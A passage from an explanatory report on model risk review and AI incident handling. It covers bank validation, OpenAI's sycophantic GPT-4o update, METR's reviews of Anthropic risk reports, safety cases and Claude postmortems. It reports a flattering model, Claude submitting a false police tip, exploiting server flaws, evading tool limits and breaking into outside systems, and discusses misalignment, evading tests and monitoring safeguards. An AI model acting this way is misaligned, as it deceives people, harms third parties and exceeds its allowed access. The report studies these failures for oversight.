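The reviewer now recommends asking everyone for a payslip. The head of car lending objects that applicants will go to a competitor. They might settle on an overlay (a manual adjustment to the model's output) that treats high-risk applicants with unverified incomes as having a 29% chance of default. But if the reviewer works for the head of car lending, the recommendation may be dropped. If the bank documents the finding, the reply and any exception, the next reviewer can check whether it did what it promised.

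A bank has much the same work to do on a model it buys as on one it builds. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still treats validating and monitoring their models as sound practice. Few hospitals validated or monitored Epic's original sepsis model.

### The London Whale

A bank can have all these procedures and still approve a bad model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its London traders had taken positions so large that competitors called one trader the London Whale. The bank's own review, published in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee's report two months later both examined a new risk model that had made the portfolio look much safer.

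The model calculated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95% of days. In January 2012 the growing portfolio helped push the bank over its VaR limit. The bank approved the new model at the end of that month, and the VaR of the office that held the portfolio fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report.

The bank's review later found that a spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the model's author had meant to divide it by their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The review concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

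Before approving the model, JPMorgan's model review group saw that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and called the process "error prone". It approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether the office had done so. The group also asked for only limited back-testing (outcomes analysis on past data) and did not examine the results closely enough. The review found signs that the group had felt pressure to approve the model quickly.

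Thorough back-testing should reveal a VaR that is half the correct size. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct VaR on one day in 20 and exceed half of it on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days, losses would exceed the halved VaR about 12 times instead of about 3.

A correct VaR might not have prevented the losses, because the model did not choose the trades and the bank's managers had other warnings. But the new figure removed one warning while the portfolio was growing. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. SR 11-7 had been in force for more than nine months when the review group approved the new model. The group had enough expertise to identify the dangerous part of the process, but lacked either the standing or the resolve to withhold approval until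 the office fixed it.

### What changed in the American guidance

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they organise it. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for validators with some independence from the people who built or used it. The new text sets no fixed interval for reviews. It still requires independence for effective challenge, but says the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

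The scope is also narrower. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that used a formula like Robodebt's income averaging could probably leave it out of its model inventory, even if it affected many customers.

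SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC, which insures deposits, words this slightly differently in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), which says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because regulators had adopted rules in 2021 against criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance.

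The case for flexibility is that banks differ. A review that suits a large trading bank can waste a small bank's money, and a reviewer who has to write a long report on the brochure model has less time for the car loan model. Some banks may also have read the old guidance too strictly. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, clarified that it did not require small community banks to validate their models every year. JPMorgan's experience gives some support to the case for flexibility, since a formal review process did not stop the bank from approving a faulty model.

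The opposing argument is that a reviewer's authority comes partly from the regulator. The head of car lending would find it harder to refuse the payslips if an examiner might ask why the bank had ignored its own validator. Banks also rank their own models, and a bank that wrongly ranks a model as immaterial will review it less and so may not discover the mistake. Public evidence cannot settle the dispute because American bank examinations are confidential and the new guidance is less than eight months old.

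The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend. The regulators call these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls, but novelty is a reason for more scrutiny, even if detailed rules would soon be out of date. A language model that summarises loan files could omit unfavourable facts about borrowers, yet the guidance would not cover it, although it covers ordinary credit scores. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, says the regulators plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", which would gather comments but not itself set expectations for banks.

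Britain and Canada have taken a broader approach. Under the principles of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, a named senior manager is responsible for model risk management, and banks should consider applying relevant controls to important rule-based methods that do not count as models. The revised guideline from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions explicitly includes AI.

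| | US, SR 11-7 | US, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Canada, revised E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2011 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 | From May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks, with effort scaled to size and complexity | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models for capital requirements | Federally regulated banks and insurers |
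| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included if it meets the definition of a model | Included |

### The GPT-4o update

AI companies also review their models before release, and they too can discount a reviewer's doubts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem.

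OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's skills in areas such as mathematics and coding, as well as safety tests. Experienced staff had also held long conversations with the model. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about a change in tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the update.

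OpenAI had noticed by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A company with fewer users, or one that was not monitoring their reactions, might have taken much longer to notice.

The A/B test was a poor check on the model's tendency to please users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training reward signals, and its A/B tests also measured such ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well. A bank would make a similar mistake if it judged its credit model by applicants' satisfaction.

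OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when the only evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also plans to list known limitations when it announces an update. The company has not said how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, or who decides.

### Giving a vague doubt its due weight

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers express doubts about 60 of the faulty updates and 135 of the 900 sound ones. A doubt then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 31% (60 ÷ 195). This is too high to ignore, but most of the doubts are mistaken, so a company that stopped every release a tester doubted would stop 135 sound updates along with the 60 faulty ones.

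The company could respond to each doubt with a short, targeted test. If the test detects 80% of the faults and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound updates, the three possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Faulty updates stopped, of 100 | Sound updates stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore doubts | 0 | 0 |
| Block after any doubt | 60 | 135 |
| Test after any doubt, and block if the test finds a fault | 48 | about 14 |

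The third rule loses 12 of the 60 catches but avoids nine tenths of the unnecessary blocks. It requires 195 tests, each of which delays a release. These figures are also invented, but a company could estimate its own by recording every doubt and what happened later.

To design a test based on a tester's concern, someone has to ask the tester which conversations seemed wrong. A person outside the launch team can then write similar prompts, such as messages from users who describe a reckless plan, and count how often the old and new versions approve. For GPT-4o, this might have turned a complaint about tone into a measurement of sycophancy, though the right test is easier to choose in hindsight. If the result is unclear, the company can release the update to a few users and measure something other than whether they like it.

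The person who decides whether to release a model should not be someone whose success depends on the launch date. For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 assigns a group of the company's own leaders to recommend safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group has expertise, but its independence is limited and it cannot stop a release by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This one decision does not show how the company treats doubts that cannot yet be quantified.

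### Challenge from outside the company

Outside reviewers have no stake in a model's launch, but they usually depend on the company for evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Even without that mistake, a small survey is weak evidence. If 15 people all answered no, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion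 on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

A reviewer who reported only whether they agreed would have hidden the survey's weakness. Anthropic could then have reused the survey for a stronger model, when the other evidence might no longer be reassuring.

The August report drew a similar verdict on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the adequacy of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident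 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions.

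METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was equally compatible with 1.97 and 1.3, so readers could not tell from it how close the speed-up was to the threshold of 2.

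METR could not publish everything it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust but cannot check the reasoning themselves.

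*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

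By the banks' standard, METR clearly has expertise, but its independence is open to question and it cannot force a change. Its reviews still show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. A revised draft of the section followed its May review, so its objections had some influence.

### Safety cases

A reviewer can challenge a conclusion more easily when the company sets out each step behind it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI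 calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, staff use and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so a reviewer who doubts the evidence can object before the model reaches more people.

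Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another, which serves as a fallback, is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

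How much confidence the argument deserves depends on its structure. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the conclusion has only a 77% chance (0.95^5). Fallbacks increase confidence. If monitoring misses 10% of dangerous actions and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, fails to contain 10%, both will fail only 1% of the time, provided the failures are independent. If one wrong setting disables both, they could fail together as often as 10% of the time. Reviewers should therefore look for causes that could make several claims fail together. One possible cause, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

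Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

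Advanced AI is also harder to review because reviewers do not yet agree on what would count as good evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of safety cases before the science can support them. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may teach a model only to do well on the tests. A bank's validators can wait for loans to go bad and then correct the model, but reviewers of a catastrophic risk need to find the problem before the harm occurs. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards, but this is difficult when a company treats much of that evidence as a commercial secret.

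## User complaints, incident reviews and near misses

Users find faults that internal reviewers did not think to test for. A single complaint is weak evidence, because people also complain about correct answers, slow connections and their own mistakes. A company gets stronger evidence by collecting complaints with details of what each user saw, grouping them by time and software version, reproducing the fault, and linking it to a change the company has made.

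Grouping complaints matters because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the total number of complaints. Suppose a company answers 1 million requests a day, and users complain about one in 1,000 normal answers and one in 100 degraded answers.

| Share of requests degraded | Complaints a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | |
| 0.8% | 1,072 | 7% |
| 16% | 2,440 | 144% |

Staff could easily overlook a 7% rise in complaints, since the number also varies with the day of the week and the news. But if all the degraded answers came from one group of servers, those 8,000 requests would produce 80 complaints instead of the usual 8. The company can see this only if it records which version and server handled each request.

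Intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. If a prompt fails on 5% of attempts, an engineer needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. To find the cause, the engineer needs a dated list of every change, including those that seemed unrelated to quality. Reversing a suspected change and watching whether the complaints stop is a good test, unless several faults overlap.

Even well-analysed complaints leave gaps, since a patient whose sepsis a model missed seldom knows that there was a model.

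### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what happened and why the company took weeks to find the causes.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers |
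| Wrongly configured servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped |

The first fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how the servers shared work increased that share, and 16% were misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up questions, so some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

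The compiler bug had been present for months, hidden by a workaround written in December 2024 for a related problem. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a shortcut to find those words quickly, and under certain conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the bug. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

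Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also releases changes to small groups first, but this reveals a fault only if someone measures its effects. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would spoil about eight in a trial group of 1,000. The routing fault then grew because of a change that staff regarded as standard. Complaints jumped on the same day, but staff did not connect them to the change.

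Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce the fault. A hospital or bank would face the same conflict between privacy and diagnosis. A feedback button that asks permission to share the conversation partly resolves it.

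Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

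On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Anthropic therefore knew about this limitation but misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

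The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an idle hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

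On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop could have been due to chance, although seeing it in two models makes that less likely. Withdrawing the instruction was easy, so the company did not need strong proof. A pre-release test of a few hundred cases could easily have missed a 3% drop.

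Many staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, so their experience differed from customers'. An internal experiment with message queues also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version. That would help, but staff had also tested public versions and missed the bug, because a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. The bug appeared only after an idle hour, and human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests all missed it. Later, given more of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug in the original change, but Opus 4.6 did not.

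In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic reported that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The improvements it promised in 2025 concerned the models and servers, but the 2026 faults were in the product built on them. A deployer that monitors only the underlying model could likewise miss faults in its own product.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. Users who expect to be blamed have less reason to send the detailed reports that Anthropic later thanked them for. Many users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models, and its account of specific faults is consistent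 with that denial. However, outsiders cannot check the motive behind a change meant to reduce cost.

Outside estimates of the damage differ widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. This does not directly conflict with the 3% figure, which covers only the length instruction on one test. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures are nearly equal and compare different models, so they give no real evidence of a decline in March.

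A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the tool directly, but in an automated process it goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". The complaint was about Claude Code handing work to a cheaper model, which users could see only in detailed logs and which the postmortem did not cover. A company that relies on user reports will therefore hear least about failures in automated work that nobody is monitoring.

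### An outside audit of Claude Code

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, director of an AI group at the chipmaker AMD. She published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read files before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected when Claude stopped early or avoided responsibility recorded no violations before 8 March, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month. The sessions all involved the same kind of work, so a change in the tasks is a less likely explanation, but other users' work may have suffered less.

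Laurenzo blamed updates from February. In the discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the February change only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered the default reasoning level in March and that a bug had discarded earlier reasoning. It did not confirm Laurenzo's individual measurements or that the February updates were to blame.

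The dates support only part of InfoQ's claim that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes in the postmortem. Laurenzo filed the analysis on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, two weeks before the length instruction was introduced. The violations began soon after 8 March, more than two weeks before the reasoning bug appeared. Of the confirmed causes, only the lower default fits the start of the decline, though the bug could have added to it in the last days of March.

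The audit was valuable even if Laurenzo named the wrong cause. Users can often tell accurately when a system's behaviour changed, but they cannot see what the company changed. A support team that rejects a report because its explanation is wrong may discard good measurements.

### Claude's actions on real websites

When an AI agent acts on somebody else's website, the people affected may not know that an AI was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government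 agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the impact minimal.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

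The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip was submitted.

The police could not have complained earlier because the tip looked like spam to them, and only Anthropic had the logs that linked it to a test. A company that lets agents act on outside sites therefore has to search its own records. It should measure separately how long it takes to find an incident and how long it then takes to tell those affected. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, but the second depends on who has authority to notify them. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations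 until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A simpler protection would be to let test agents read pages freely but require approval for any submission, since a list of forbidden actions will always omit some that nobody thought of.

### Learning from near misses

The false tip was a near miss, meaning a failure that was caught or that did no harm by luck. A spam filter stopped it, but the next one might have got through.

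Near misses reveal a weakness sooner than harm does because they are more common. Suppose an AI system produces five dangerous outputs a month and staff catch 95% of them. Harm then occurs about once every four months, and the chance of harm in the first month is 22%. In the same month, staff will probably catch four or five dangerous outputs. If they record these, the organisation can investigate before anyone is hurt.

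Aviation has the best-known system for collecting near-miss reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

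The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for details, then remove identifying information and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name. If they see a hazard, they alert those who can correct it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs.

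A hospital could copy much of this for its AI tools by sending reports to a safety office that has no role in staff appraisals. Each report would need to record the time, the software version, the output, the correct answer and how someone noticed the error. But a nurse may not realise that a plausible score is wrong, whereas pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain.

Hospitals have long had general incident reporting, with mixed results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not consider the other events reportable. Hospitals made few changes to policy or practice in response to the reports they received.

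Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital incident reporting. They found some evidence that reports led to changes in local settings and procedures, but little evidence that patient outcomes improved or that managers changed the underlying conditions. They found no strong evidence that reporting systems outperformed other ways of finding errors. It is hard to attribute better outcomes to a reporting system, so weak evidence does not prove that the system had no effect. Carl Macrae (2016) argued that health care had put too much effort into collecting large numbers of reports and too little into investigating them. An organisation with limited staff may learn more by thoroughly investigating ten AI near misses than by only logging a thousand.

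### Blameless review

Organisations use blameless reviews so that staff feel safe describing their own mistakes fully. Investigators assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for the conditions that made the mistake possible. Software companies such as Google and Etsy popularised this form of postmortem.

In its account of the compiler bug that affected Claude, Anthropic asks why removing an old workaround seemed safe and why no test revealed the result, and the answers led to new tests. A review that looked for someone to blame could have stopped at the engineer who removed the workaround. Punishing that engineer would mainly have taught others to leave old workarounds in place and say little about them.

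Blameless review suits honest errors, but it would have been the wrong approach to the Robodebt officials who intentionally misled colleagues and the Ombudsman. An organisation that protects an employee from blame is also still responsible to the people it harmed. The Philadelphia police did not need to know which engineer wrote the instructions, but they were entitled to a prompt warning and an explanation.

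Each change a review recommends needs a named person and a date, as with a register of staff doubts. Few controlled studies compare blameless reviews with other kinds, so the case for blameless reviews rests mainly on engineers' experience and research into why people stay silent.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

An organisation with two sources of reports can use their overlap to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

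Suppose staff report 60 failures of an AI system in a year. An audit finds 40, of which 8 were among those that staff had reported. The audit therefore found 8 of the 60 known failures, or 13%. If it found the same share of all failures, its 40 finds are 13% of the total:

total = (found by staff × found by audit) ÷ found by both

= (60 × 40) ÷ 8 = 300

Together the two sources found 92 different failures (60 + 40 − 8), so about 208 of the estimated 300 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. The estimated total would be 480 with 5 shared failures and 200 with 12, and chance could easily produce either overlap.

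A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the sources are independent, meaning that a failure reported by staff is no more likely than any other to turn up in the audit. In practice, some failures are obvious and appear in both sources. The table shows a system with 1,000 failures that produces almost the same counts.

| | Failures | Found by staff | Found by audit | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
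| Easy to spot | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Hard to spot | 900 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 8.4 |

The formula gives about 300, less than a third of the true number, because the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy cases. When two sources tend to find the same failures, the estimate is best read as a minimum. The estimate also excludes any failure that neither source could detect.

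The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if staff correct errors before the auditors look or if nobody recognises that two records describe the same incident. Auditing randomly chosen outputs avoids most of these problems, provided the auditors see the original outputs and can recognise every failure. In this example, staff reported 8 of the 40 failures the auditors found, so such an audit would put the share of failures staff catch at 20%.

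Anthropic's first search for a more serious kind of incident missed a case. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

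The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude may also overlook the same things in every transcript, and repeating the search would not reveal them.

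### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for failures that neither staff nor ordinary users would notice. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while, it sometimes stopped repeating the word and reproduced text from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later, which gave the company time to respond.

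Coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security, works less smoothly for AI. Many security programmes cover stolen data and broken access controls but not wrong or biased answers. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, excluded the content of model responses when it opened in April 2023. A researcher who tests a model aggressively may also break the terms of service and lose their account.

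*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also calls for a way to pass reports on to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A useful report on an AI system gives the version, the date, the exact prompt and a count, such as 12 wrong answers in 50 attempts, because a single screenshot is much harder to act on.

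Open channels also attract poor reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI. Requiring a reproducible example removes many of these. But it can exclude patients or benefits claimants who have real evidence of harm but no access to the system, so they need a channel where staff do the technical work.

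### How many organisations have a process

Surveys suggest that many organisations have no set process for handling AI incidents. In 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) combined two polls of more than 850 business leaders with an analysis of company reports (*Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep*, 2025). AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reports that 29% had a process for managing AI incidents and 32% had one for logging problems or inaccuracies.

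BSI published a further study, *The cost of AI failure*, in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents. That would be a large rise in a year, and the number may be a mix-up with the 2025 study, in which 47% of businesses controlled AI through formal processes of any kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. BSI's own summary of the new study, in *Human by Design* (2026), says that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 38% had an AI governance programme.

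Having a process for handling incidents does not always lead to change. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey, commissioned by IBM, of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those said they had changed their AI policy in response, though some incidents may have needed only a technical repair. The figures are self-reported and cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

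ISACA, an association for technology auditors, found that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise in responding to an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). An exercise for silent failures could scatter ten complaints among ordinary ones and measure how long staff take to find the change that caused the ten.

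## Reporting failures to regulators and shared databases

Laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report certain incidents involving AI to regulators, partly so that regulators can protect other users of the same system. Most of these duties begin when someone recognises a harm and suspects that the AI contributed to it. A silent failure seldom raises that suspicion, because the harm looks like something that also happens without AI, such as a death from sepsis or a refused loan.

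### Who has to report, and when

The table summarises the main duties. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | Article 73 requires no publication |
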